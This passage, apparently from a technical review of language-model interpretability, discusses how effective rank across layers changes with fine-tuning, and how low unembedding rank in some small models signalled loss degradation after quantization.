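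Measuring the rank in each layer also showed where the model changed. Fine-tuning on number series lowered the average rank across layers from about 50 to 27, but the middle layers gained dimensions while the early and late ones lost them. Roger and colleagues believe that the model reuses its middle layers for forecasting. In a model trained on the same series from random weights, the rank fell from about 440 to 10 within 500 steps, and every layer lost dimensions. Fine-tuning has no consistent effect on rank, since supervised fine-tuning on chat data raised it in Tülu.

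Kulkarni and colleagues provide the best example of rank exposing a weakness that the usual loss missed. They tested their models after quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory. Some of the smallest models, trained with weak weight decay, predicted text well even though their unembedding matrices had extremely low effective rank. After quantization, their loss became much worse. The low rank was a warning, although quantizing a copy of the model and measuring its loss again would have exposed the weakness directly.
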